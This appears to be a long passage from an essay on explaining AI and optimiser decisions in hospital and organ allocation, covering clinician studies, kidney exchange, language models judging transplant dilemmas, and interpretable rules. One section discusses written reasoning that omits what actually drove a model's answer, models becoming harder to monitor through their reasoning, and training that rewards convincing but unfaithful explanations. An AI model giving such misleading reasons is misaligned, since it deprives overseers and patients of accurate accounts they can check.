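The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased models, and the difference could have been due to chance. Jabbour was surprised, because the team had designed the heat maps to make the fault obvious. The heat maps may have helped so little because they show which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not how. A sentence saying that the model had counted the patient's age against the evidence might have worked better.

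Accuracy fell further without explanations, so the experiment shows that they did little good, not that they did harm. Other researchers have sometimes read too much into this result. For example, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall while arguing that explanations can be counterproductive and that hospitals should rely on verification instead.

Newer studies are mostly consistent with this. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with a model's predictions, and 14.3 days when they also saw similar images that the model had learned from. The last improvement was small enough that it could have been chance. Some clinicians did worse with explanations, and neither their experience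 nor their earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit. The model's own average error was only 9.4 days, so the clinicians could have improved most by relying on it more. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%, a gain that could also have been chance.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations also failed to help people recover from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw its explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. The estimates were imprecise, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

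Explanations do help some clinicians. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experts gained nothing significant. It also cites a study in which radiologists did better when the explanation pointed to features of the image than when it compared the image with typical examples. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But inexperienced people can also be easier to mislead. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) discusses a study of skin diagnoses in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

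These experiments concern diagnosis and similar tasks, where the clinician's answer can be compared with a right one. They are weaker evidence about allocation, where explanations might help staff notice an unfair criterion even if they don't improve anyone's predictions. On the other hand, a doctor who doubts a diagnosis of pneumonia can order another test, but no test can show how Ruth would have done in intensive care.

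Hospitals could instead hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but clinicians missed more patients who had the condition. The researchers also knew which predictions were wrong and withheld all of them, which would be harder in practice. If a hospital withheld Ruth's estimate because it was unreliable, the doctors would still have to choose which of the two patients gets the one bed.

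## Why do optimisers and language models pose further difficulties?

Ruth's daughter wanted to know why the model had given her mother only 8 points. But a patient can lose out even when nobody disputes her estimate, because an optimiser decides for all the patients at once, and her result depends on what it decides for the others. Language models pose a different problem because they can give a fluent reason for any answer, whether or not that reason played a part in producing the answer.

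### Two beds and three patients

Suppose a hospital has one bed with a dialysis machine, one ordinary bed and three patients. The table shows how much each patient would benefit from each bed, on whatever scale the hospital uses.

| Patient | Dialysis bed | Ordinary bed |
|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 0 |
| Q | 9 | 8 |
| R | 5 | 5 |

The hospital wants the largest total benefit, so an optimiser puts P in the dialysis bed and Q in the ordinary one, for a total of 16. R gets no bed. The next best arrangement puts Q in the dialysis bed and R in the ordinary one, for a total of 14.

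If P had gone to a different hospital, the second arrangement would have been the best available and R would have had the ordinary bed. R therefore lost that bed because of P, even though P could never have used it. P needed the dialysis machine, so Q went into the ordinary bed and nothing was left for R.

No fact about R alone explains this, since her benefit is the same whether or not P is there. The hospital could truthfully tell her that the ordinary bed went to someone who would benefit more from it. But R could then ask why that patient, Q, wasn't in the dialysis bed, where Q would have benefited even more, and the hospital would have to mention P to answer. SHAP would also leave out P's role if it divided the credit only among the facts about R.

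Staff can check every arrangement by hand when there are three patients, but 20 patients can fill 10 different beds in about 670 billion ways. The reason for refusing one patient may also involve several others.

Kidney exchange programmes already make decisions like this. A patient and a relative who is willing to donate but incompatible join the programme as a pair, and the programme looks for swaps in which each donor gives a kidney to another pair's patient. *Maximum Matchings in Graphs for Allocating Kidney Paired Donation* (2017) treats this as one problem for a central planner, who assigns each pair to a swap or leaves it unmatched. According to *Improving Policy-Constrained Kidney Exchange via Pre-Screening* (2020), exchanges account for about 10% of US kidney transplants, and people usually can't find the most efficient set of swaps by hand.

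An unmatched patient needs to know whether any permitted swap could have included her. If none could, she might look for another donor. If one could, but it would have deprived other patients of transplants, she is owed a defence of the policy of maximizing the total. Planned swaps also fail. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) lists illness, pregnancy, death and laboratory tests that contradict the computer's prediction of a match, so a patient can lose a transplant because someone she has never met fell ill.

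### Prices and changes that would have helped

Optimisers can produce shadow prices, which measure how much the total would rise if the hospital had a little more of something scarce. In the example, a second ordinary bed would go to R and add 5 to the total. A second dialysis bed would add 6, because Q would move into it and R would take the ordinary bed. Shadow prices are useful to managers deciding what to buy.

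A price can also serve as a threshold that a patient's gain from a bed must meet. Suppose the price is 7.5 for the dialysis bed and 6 for the ordinary bed. P and Q then do best with the beds they got, while R, who would gain only 5 from either bed, does best without one. The hospital could give R this reason without mentioning the other patients.

Other prices also fit the same decision. The ordinary bed's price could be anything from 5 to 7, as long as the dialysis bed's price is at least 1 higher than that and no higher than 8. R might hear that she fell 2 points short or that she reached the bar exactly, depending on which prices the software found. A hospital that wanted to use prices in its letters would have to settle on one way of choosing them.

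R could instead ask what would have changed the result. Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, argue that the methods for solving these problems are too difficult to explain to a non-expert, and develop three kinds of counterfactual explanation instead:

- A weak explanation gives a change after which at least one of the best arrangements includes R. If her benefit from the ordinary bed were 7, giving it to her and moving Q to the dialysis bed would tie with the current arrangement at 16.
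- A strong explanation gives a change after which every best arrangement includes her. Her benefit from the ordinary bed would have to be more than 7.
- A relative explanation gives a change after which the hospital could include her and still reach a chosen target. If the target were 15, a benefit of 6 would be enough.

Weak and strong explanations appear too hard to compute for large problems. Kurtz and colleagues showed that software can find relative explanations in about the time it takes to solve the original problem, but the hospital then has to defend its target. Their methods also assume that quantities can vary smoothly, as with kilograms of food, whereas hospital beds must be allocated whole. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) extends weak and strong explanations to all-or-nothing decisions. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations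 in Integer Optimization* (2026) reported that only a few methods could handle such decisions, and proposed a faster one that gives approximate answers.

Some true answers would be of little use to R. She would have had a bed if P's benefit from dialysis had been below 6, or if Q's had been above 11. It would be odd to tell her that she missed out because another patient would gain too little from a machine that R doesn't need.

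Kurtz and colleagues also recommend a simpler method, forcing the result that someone wants and seeing how much the total falls. If the hospital had to give R a bed, the total would fall from 16 to 14. The best short explanation for R is probably "We could have given you a bed, but the patients as a group would have benefited less." It is accurate and easy to compute, and R can see that her real disagreement may be with the goal.

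People who understand an optimiser's answer may still reject it. Kurtz and colleagues describe a plan to optimise school bus routes and start times in Boston. The plan would have saved $12 million a year and cut the share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%. It would also have changed the start times of 85% of schools, typically by an hour. Some of the communities that stood to lose objected strongly, and the school district dropped the plan. Better explanations might have helped, but some opponents probably already understood the plan.

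### Reasons that depend on other patients' records

A full answer to R would mention P and Q, whose medical records are private. Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019) point out in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* that people need explanations of decisions like this even when the optimiser is completely open. In their example, a school timetable makes Bob teach until 4 p.m. because Alice can't teach after 2 p.m. The school has to decide whether to tell Bob about Alice's constraint, and that decision may depend on whether Bob and Alice are friends.

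Kraus and colleagues would choose the true explanation that most satisfies the user. That is a risky aim for a hospital. Henning and Langenbach found that even an empty reason makes a decision seem fairer, so the most satisfying true explanation may tell R very little.

Sometimes partial disclosure is enough. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) uses the example of an auction in which the price keeps falling until someone bids. If bidders can see only their own bids, a loser knows that she bid too late but not how much earlier she should have bid. Publishing every bid would show her this, but it would also expose everyone else. If instead all the bidders see a signal when the first bid arrives, the loser can work out when she needed to bid without learning who beat her. The researchers also wrote software that checks whether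 a system reveals enough to explain its results and keeps private what it should.

For R, the equivalent might be a bed's price or the fall in the total from 16 to 14. In a small unit, though, even "another patient needed the dialysis machine" could identify P to a family that has sat in the same waiting room for days. If the hospital says nothing, R cannot see that it treated her fairly. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) raises this problem for any system that withholds other people's information. The hospital could let an appeal panel see all three records and tell R whether the decision was correct. The Court of Justice accepted a similar arrangement for trade secrets and other people's data in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

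### Holding a bed for someone who has not arrived

An allocation rule can also turn a patient away to keep a bed free for someone who may arrive later. Suppose an intensive care unit has one free bed and a patient who would gain 5 units of benefit from it tonight. On 60% of nights, an emergency patient arrives who would gain 10. Keeping the bed free has an expected benefit of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so a rule that maximises expected benefit turns tonight's patient away. On the other 40% of nights, she is turned away and nobody uses the bed.

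The unit can explain this by giving the forecast and the policy, and her family could check how often such emergencies have come in. Whether the bed was empty or full the next morning wouldn't show whether the decision was right.

In reinforcement learning, a computer works out a policy of this kind for a whole series of decisions. It estimates the value of each possible action and picks the action with the highest value:

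value of an action = reward now + expected value of what follows

Anyone can see where the 6 in the example comes from, but when a neural network estimates the values, there may be no written forecast to check.

In *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning*, Melehy, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained such a policy on the records of more than 43,000 US liver patients. For each MELD score in a patient's record, the policy could give her an available liver, keep her waiting or take her off the list. Its rewards depended on changes in her MELD score and on how her case ended.

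The researchers then tested the policy on patients whose records they had not used in training. The policy avoided the original match for 73% of those whose new liver had failed or who had died within a year of the operation. Of the patients whose transplants had succeeded, 93% still received one under the policy. It also found a possible liver for 47% of those who had died or become too ill while waiting, though nobody knows how the new matches would have turned out. The policy led to about 6,900 transplants on average, compared with the 5,334 that doctors had carried out.

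Melehy and colleagues interpreted the policy by comparing the matches it chose with matches that had succeeded. The policy tended to choose patients with lower MELD scores, and the discarded livers it used were healthier than the other discards. A patient with a high score could learn from this that the policy often passes over people like her, but not whether it kept her waiting because a better liver was likely to come along or because the operation was too dangerous.

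Some of the reasons for the policy can still be explained, because people made the choices behind it. The researchers decided how to weigh each outcome, and they selected a cautious version of the policy over versions that transplanted more patients. A hospital could publish and defend those choices even if nobody could understand how the network works. It would need to justify favouring lower MELD scores, since this departs from the current US ranking's goal of prioritising need.

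### When the reason is a draw

Sometimes a patient misses out only because of chance. When NHSBT's software selects the variant-syndrome list in a random draw, the patient at the top of the main list misses that liver for reasons unrelated to her. She can still ask why NHSBT uses a draw, what the odds were and how anyone knows that it was fair.

A draw is easy to justify when patients have equal claims, or when nobody can show whose claim is stronger. It is harder to prove that the draw took place as described, because the loser sees the same result whether the software picked at random or someone interfered. NHSBT could record every draw and let an outside body count the results. In 1,000 draws, the smaller list should be picked about 100 times, and a count below 81 or above 119 would happen by chance only about one time in 20.

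Optimisers can also settle ties arbitrarily without anyone noticing. If R's benefit from the ordinary bed were 7, two arrangements would tie with a total of 16, one leaving out R and the other P. Kurtz and colleagues note that when several solutions are equally good, the result can depend on which algorithm the analyst uses. R might lose a bed because her record came lower in a file. Hospitals should check for ties and break them with a published rule or an open draw.

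### Language models choosing between kidney patients

If a hospital asked a language model to choose between two patients, the model would probably give a confident answer in some cases and suggest a coin toss in others. It may be hard to predict which it would do in a given case.

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine models the same dilemmas that earlier researchers had given to people. In each dilemma, two patients needed the one available kidney. One set of 14 choices described the patients by age, alcohol consumption and number of dependents, and the researchers gave each model this set 60 times.

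When patients differed only in age or drinking, most models, like most people, favoured the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Models and people disagreed more about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer. The models' answers also varied much less than people's. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models with reported figures.

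Another set of 28 choices showed how the models combined several facts. People generally put age first, but they might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever else was true. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Such rules are easy to state after testing, but a hospital that read only a model's answer to a single case would not know that one fact had decided it.

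When also given the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly and the models almost never did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still much less than people. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference overall.

The researchers then trained four smaller models further on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58% of those people's later choices to predicting 77%. A decision tree trained on the same choices predicted 78%, so the language model was harder to understand but no more accurate. Further training also taught the models to flip coins, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

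Three of the same researchers later got almost the opposite result. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 newer models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 versions. In the test cases, two patients needed the same kidney, and one had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. Participants could give the kidney to either patient or decide at random.

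People and models held such a patient about equally responsible for the harmful behaviour, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. But 67.6% of people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while models that reasoned before answering did so only 9.4% of the time and models that did not, 24.7%. Most versions of the models nearly always chose at random. On a seven-point scale of unfairness, the models rated deciding by behaviour 5.6, compared with 3.9 for people.

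Llama 4 Scout was an exception and almost always chose the patient without the harmful habit. Nearly all the model versions gave more weight than people did to whether the patient with the habit could have known the risks. Among models without extended reasoning, the share of answers that favoured the patient without the habit fell from 37.4% when the other patient knew the risks to 12.6% when she had no access to the information.

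Hosseini and colleagues found that the wording didn't explain the difference from the earlier study, since the models still chose at random when the option was worded as "flip a coin". They think the difference came from the cases. In their study, the two patients differed only in the harmful behaviour, which had no effect on how well a transplant would work.

The models' advice that blame shouldn't decide who gets a kidney may well be right, although Hosseini and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on this. A hospital that followed the advice would still adopt a policy on blame that no committee had approved and that might change with the next version of the model. It would be safer for the hospital to decide the policy itself and use a language model for other work, such as auditing kidney allocation rules that people have already written.

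### An AI transplant committee

In 2026, Hasjim, Azarfar and colleagues published a more realistic test in The Lancet Digital Health. Before a US patient can join the liver waiting list, a committee must decide whether a transplant is suitable. The researchers simulated such a committee with four copies of a language model, called agents, which played a liver specialist, a surgeon, a cardiologist and a social worker. The agents read a summary of each case and recommended for or against a transplant.

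*Agentic AI for interdisciplinary clinical decision support in high-stakes care* (Kolbinger and Kather, 2026), an editorial about the study, reports results for 8,412 cases. The committee was right 98.2% of the time about conditions that rule out a transplant, 94.9% about benefit at six months and 92.0% about benefit at one year.

The study's design weakens these results. According to York University's *Can AI reduce bias in liver transplant waitlists?*, all the real patients had received transplants, and the researchers invented the patients whose conditions ruled out a transplant. So the study can't show how the committee would have judged people whom human committees turned down, which is the problem of selective labels again. The study also treated survival after the operation as the "benefit", without estimating how long the patient would have lived without it.

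In the records that Melehy and colleagues used, which come from the same US registry, only about 7% of recipients died or lost the new liver within a year. If the committee's cases were similar, a rule that approved everyone would have been correct about 93% of the time.

The committee recommended transplants slightly less often for women, Hispanic and multiracial patients, and people with bile duct diseases. It also recommended them less often for people from well-off areas and people whose education had stopped at grade school. Kolbinger and Kather nevertheless describe its decisions as fair overall. UHN's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making*, from the Toronto hospital network where the team works, says that many of the errors involved cancer or complicated medical histories, and that the team is now testing the system at several centres in different countries. Hospitals have not yet tested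 it on patients awaiting a decision.

Kolbinger and Kather think systems like this have an advantage over older models because they produce "auditable reasoning traces" that document the reasons for a recommendation. Hasjim and colleagues offer evidence about the reasoning by measuring how closely each agent's recommendations matched different facts about the patient. The cardiologist agent, for example, concentrated on heart disease, but this was to be expected because the researchers had told it to act as a cardiologist. A human committee could check whether the stated reasons were medically sound. To call the trace an explanation of the decision, the committee would also need to know that those reasons produced the recommendation.

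### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

A language model can generate a reason before or after its answer. If a doctor asks for the reason afterwards, that text can't have influenced the answer, and the model may just produce the kind of reason people usually give. Reasoning that comes first is more informative because the model uses it as input when generating the answer. Even then, the network does many calculations that never appear in the text.

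Suppose a hospital asks a language model to choose between Ruth and Idris. It recommends Idris and writes that Ruth's kidneys are failing. Staff can test this reason by running the case 100 times with her real address, a nursing home, and 100 times as if she lived at home. They need many runs because the same model can answer the same question differently. If the model recommends Ruth 5 times with the nursing home address and 60 times without it, but writes only about her kidneys each time, its written reasoning has left out the effect of where she lives.

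Researchers have found models' written reasoning surprisingly useful for catching unwanted behaviour, especially on complex tasks, where models tend to rely on writing out the steps. But it may be getting less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

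A current language model could probably choose between two short patient summaries without writing anything down, because the task is easy compared with a long calculation. Its written reasons for an allocation decision are therefore less trustworthy than the written steps of a long calculation.

It also affects how to read the study of blame. Hosseini and colleagues examined the reasoning of models that held a patient highly responsible but still chose at random. In most cases, the text acknowledged the patient's responsibility, then set it aside in favour of fairness or equal treatment. The researchers conclude that the models deliberately refused to let blame decide. The models' answers about unfairness fit this conclusion, but training may instead have given the models a habit of avoiding such choices, which the text then justifies with a respectable reason. Hosseini and colleagues doubt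 that training to avoid controversy explains the whole pattern, partly because the preference for chance was, if anything, stronger with more reasoning. But longer reasoning is still text from the model, so it can't settle whether that text reflects how the model made its choice.

Further training could make the problem worse. If developers reward a model for giving reasons that readers find convincing, it may get better at convincing them without its explanations becoming more faithful, like the hired rhetorician that Lim and colleagues describe.

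### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also study a network's internal calculations directly. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts work together. Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because developers increasingly need to understand unwanted behaviour in current models and catch it as it happens. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are promising, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

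Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, he argues that the field gave up too early on studying individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons. With newer tools and models, he estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron signals in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, such as responding to text about the Titanic, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the share depends on what counts as one job.

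Other recent work partly supports him. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that individual neurons could help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that someone had altered, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than tools trained for the purpose. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) welcomed the Goodfire results but noted that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished designs. A hospital that rents such a model from its developer can't look at the neurons.

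Knowing what each neuron in a language model does would not be enough to explain a decision. Each tree in a large ensemble may be readable even though the ensemble is too big to follow, and a language model has far more parts.

A hospital may learn more by asking a narrower question, such as whether the model was representing Ruth's nursing home when it wrote about her kidneys. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations and picks up intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than earlier versions did. The Anthropic team asks readers to treat such results as preliminary, like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

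## How much accuracy does an explainable allocation rule give up?

A hospital could avoid many of these problems by choosing a model that people can read. The usual objection is that black boxes predict better, so more patients die when a hospital chooses a readable model. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice".

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones on tabular data (records of named facts such as age and creatinine), if the facts are well chosen. She reasoned that when an outcome is hard to predict, many different models fit the data about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. People can also improve a model they can read, because they notice when it relies on a mistake in the data. One of her examples is a short list of rules about age, sex and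 past offences that predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS.

Most allocation data are tabular, so Rudin's argument that interpretable models are often as accurate as black-box models applies to them better than to X-rays. But this may not hold in every case, so a hospital needs to know how large the accuracy gap is for its own decision.

Patients may also lose less than the gap in accuracy suggests. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue that a less accurate model that clinicians understand could do more good than a black box they ignore. This argument is stronger for models that advise staff than for a score that ranks patients automatically.

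### When should a donor kidney leave the queue?

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on organ allocation. In the US, the organisations that recover donor kidneys offer each one to patients in a ranked order. The kidney deteriorates with each refusal because refusals take time. In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors were never transplanted. Staff can offer a kidney out of sequence to someone who is likely to accept it, but they then pass over patients with higher priority.

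Pollack and colleagues wanted to predict which kidneys need this. They used records of 143,821 kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025, and set aside 21,574 for testing. Their models estimate *p*, the chance that someone in the first 100 places on the list will accept the kidney.

If staff keep a kidney in sequence and nobody in the first 100 places accepts it, the cost is 1. If they send it out of sequence when someone would have accepted it, the cost is β, which measures how bad it is to pass over patients needlessly. The expected costs are:

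cost of keeping the kidney in sequence = 1 − *p*

cost of sending it out of sequence = β × *p*

Keeping the kidney in sequence has an expected loss no greater than sending it out if *p* is at least 1/(1 + β). Suppose *p* is 0.6, so the expected loss from keeping it in sequence is 0.4. If β is 0.5, the expected loss from sending it out is 0.3, so it should leave the sequence. If β is 1, that loss rises to 0.6, so it should stay. The decision therefore depends on β even when the prediction is the same. The researchers chose 0.5 for their main results, which puts the threshold at two-thirds, and left it to later work to ask staff what the value should be.

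Their black box is a gradient-boosted ensemble of trees. The readable alternative combines one decision tree with 80 rules taken from a random forest. Each rule or tree branch describes a group of kidneys. Using a separate set of records, the researchers measured how often such kidneys were accepted early and calculated a 99% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in a limited sample. The rule keeps the kidney in sequence if the whole range is above the threshold, sends it out if the whole range is below, and otherwise abstains.

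For example, one branch covers kidneys with a poor quality score, heavy scarring and damaged blood vessels. Their range is 3% to 7%, so they leave the sequence. Another branch covers kidneys with a good quality score but some scarring. Their range is 49% to 71%, which includes the 67% threshold, so the branch abstains.

A kidney can match several of the forest rules, which give a decision only if all the matching rules agree. If the tree and the forest rules give the same decision, or only one of them gives a decision, the system follows it. If their decisions conflict or neither gives one, a person decides.

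Staff could then give a patient a real reason for passing them over, namely that fewer than one in ten kidneys like this one are accepted for any of the first 100 patients on the list. They would still have to explain the choice of recipient.

### What the readable rules cost

The rules decided what to do with 93.5% of the test kidneys. Nobody knows what staff would have done with the other 6.5%, so the researchers let the black box decide those.

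| Method | Correct decisions | Average cost per kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney quality score alone | 73.9% | 0.180 |
| Regression on five facts | 75.8% | 0.165 |
| One decision tree | 78.8% | 0.151 |
| Readable rules, with the black box for deferred kidneys | 80.2% | 0.143 |
| Black box | 81.5% | 0.131 |

The combined system's average cost was 9.1% above the black box's. The increase would be larger if readable rules were used for every kidney, because the combined system left the kidneys that the rules couldn't decide to the black box. The tree alone had a cost about 15% above the black box's.

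About two-thirds of the loss came from the 14.2% of test kidneys that only one of the two sets of rules, the tree or the forest, could decide. The two agreed on 79.4% of the test kidneys and were right on 84.9% of these, compared with 85.3% for the black box. If people also reviewed the kidneys that only one set could decide, and did as well as the black box, the loss would fall to 3.1%, but they would have to review about one kidney in five instead of one in fifteen.

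These results partly support Rudin. The five-fact regression did clearly worse than the black box, though it also used far less information. Carefully built rules came within 1.3 percentage points of the black box.

Whether 1.3 points is a small loss depends on what happens to the kidneys. The test set included 2,738 kidneys that staff had discarded despite quality scores outside the worst range. The readable system flagged 1,920 of these for placement out of sequence, and the black box flagged 2,079. The test set covered about 15% of the records from six and a half years, so the difference of 159 corresponds to roughly 160 kidneys a year across all the records. If each of those kidneys would have saved a life, London would have a strong case against the readable rules.

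Pollack and colleagues write that between 1,920 and 2,079 patients could have received a good kidney. These figures are better read as an upper limit, because the study did not test whether anyone would have accepted the flagged kidneys out of sequence, or how well the kidneys would have worked. Some probably had faults that aren't in the records.

Flagging kidneys also disadvantages the patients whom staff pass over. Based on the error rates, the readable system would have sent about 2,400 test kidneys out of sequence that someone in the first 100 places would have taken, compared with about 2,300 for the black box. Neither system chooses who should get a flagged kidney, and earlier research found socioeconomic differences among the people who receive kidneys out of sequence.

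### Checking what the rules learned

All these models learned which kidneys surgeons accepted in the past, not which transplants succeeded. Acceptance can depend on more than the organ. In a study of more than 160,000 US transplant candidates, the odds that doctors accepted an organ were lower for Black patients than for similar White patients, by 20% for lungs and 7% for livers (MIT, 2025). The researchers think medical differences they could not measure may explain some of this. The kidney models use facts about donors, not patients, so they would not copy this pattern directly, but they could still learn to avoid kidneys that surgeons refuse out of habit.

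Because the rules are readable, people can check them for such habits. Pollack and colleagues gave an AI agent, built on GPT-6, the 113 rules and branches that had helped decide where kidneys went. The agent compared them with 20 research papers and guidance documents it had chosen, and recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. If staff followed this advice, the rules could still decide where 81% of the test kidneys go.

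All eight rules that the agent would reverse send kidneys out of sequence. Six concern donors with high creatinine, which can be a sign of a recent kidney injury. One of the six covers kidneys with good quality scores from donors with very high creatinine, for which the range was 16% to 53%. Recent studies suggest that injured kidneys can last as long as others after a transplant if nothing else is wrong with them.

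However, the case for reversing these rules is incomplete, because the studies suggest that surgeons should accept such kidneys but don't show that they will. If surgeons keep refusing them, leaving these kidneys in sequence will waste more of them. Pollack and colleagues recognise this when they discuss one of the eight rules. The finding may be more useful as advice to surgeons than as a correction to the system.

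The audit was a demonstration. The agent chose both the literature and the criteria, its instructions encouraged it to be permissive about keeping or reversing rules, and the researchers say doctors still need to check its conclusions. A human reader might also question the rules that depend on whether the record gives California as the state, and another that uses a donor height below 65 cm, which probably just picks out very young children. Both would be much harder to notice in a black box.

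### Equal accuracy, different patients

*The effectiveness, equity and explainability of health service resource allocation* (van de Klundert, de Vries and colleagues, 2025) reports two simulations in which the least explainable methods added little. The first simulation concerned mobile teams that offer contraception in remote Ugandan villages. Each team works about 220 days a year and has to decide how often to visit each village.

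An optimiser found the best timetable, but a simple rule came within 1% of it. The rule groups villages by their average number of clients per visit and gives each group a fixed interval between visits, such as one, three or six months. It did almost as well as the optimiser even when the researchers gave extra weight to young clients and people with little access to contraception elsewhere. Staff can also correct the grouping by moving a village that looked busy only because the team came on market days. Visiting every village equally often would be even easier to explain, but it did poorly.

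Van de Klundert and colleagues trained three models on US kidney transplants from 2011 to 2013 to predict how long a new kidney would last. They measured accuracy with the C-index, the chance that a model correctly predicts which of two patients' kidneys will last longer. They then simulated 30 years of giving each kidney to the compatible patient in whom it was predicted to last longest.

| | Cox regression | Decision tree | Random forest |
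|---|---|---|---|
| C-index | 0.610 | 0.600 | 0.610 |
| Black patients who got a kidney | 68.8% | 58.7% | 58.6% |
| Hispanic patients who got a kidney | 62.4% | 62.5% | 56.2% |
| White patients who got a kidney | 63.0% | 62.3% | 70.0% |
| Average wait for those who got one | 237 days | 1,279 days | 587 days |

The random forest, the black-box model here, was no more accurate than the Cox regression. None of the models did much better than guessing, which would score 0.5. The records may contain too little information about how long a kidney will last for a complex model to do better, and better data could change that. The simulations also ignored tissue matching, and the researchers describe their evidence as weak.

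The models differed much more in whom they selected than in how accurate they were. The regression favoured Black patients partly because it overestimated how long their kidneys would last. The tree gave so many patients the same prediction that waiting time decided most cases. So a hospital that picked a readable model because it was just as accurate would still have to justify choosing it over the others.

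### The US lung score

A health service loses no accuracy by publishing how much it values urgency compared with distance, because only predictions can be more or less accurate. The US lung score is the clearest example of a rule with published weights. The transplant service could replace the formulas that predict survival with a black-box model and still publish the weights, but patients wouldn't know why the model had rated their own urgency so low.

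The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which makes US allocation policy, set out the score's components (OPTN, 2021) before the score came into use in March 2023. To choose the weights, the network inferred priorities from people's choices and simulated how different balances of urgency, survival and distance would affect patients. The current weights took effect on 7 May 2026, according to HRSA.

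| What earns points | Maximum from 2023 | Maximum since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Blood type, antibodies or height that make matching harder | 15 | 14.17 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Being close to the donor | 10 | 15 |

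The score seems to have worked well at first. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (Krynychka and Hartwig, 2026) reports that early studies found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. (Hartwig chairs OPTN's lung committee.) The trade magazine RT reports that the most urgent 5% of patients were about a third as likely to die waiting as such patients were under the system used before 2017. But patients with blood type O unexpectedly got fewer transplants, and OPTN raised their points in September 2023, according to Neeraj Sinha's public comment to HRSA.

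In October 2025, HRSA reported that staff were placing more lungs out of sequence and that the rise coincided with the new score. The proposed remedy was to give distance more weight so that fewer hospitals would appear near the top of each list. According to OPTN (2025), all 12 lung committee members who voted preferred to make no change and keep monitoring. Placement out of sequence was already falling, and the committee worried about short patients, children and people with blood type O. When asked for a second choice, nine members picked the version that OPTN later adopted and three abstained.

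Three days later, the board approved it as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025). Simulations had linked weights above 15% to more deaths on the waiting list. That is a reason not to go above 15%, but it does not show that 15% is better than 10%. The change expires after 12 months unless the board makes it permanent.

The change is larger than it looks from the new weight, because the board also changed how points fall with distance. Under the old formulas, a patient whose hospital was 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 points fewer than one 400 nautical miles away, and now the difference is 9 points. Suppose the more distant patient is sicker and leads by 5 points on everything else. Under the old score, she would have come first by about 3.7 points. Under the new one, her lead on everything else shrinks to 4.7 points, and she comes second by about 4.3.

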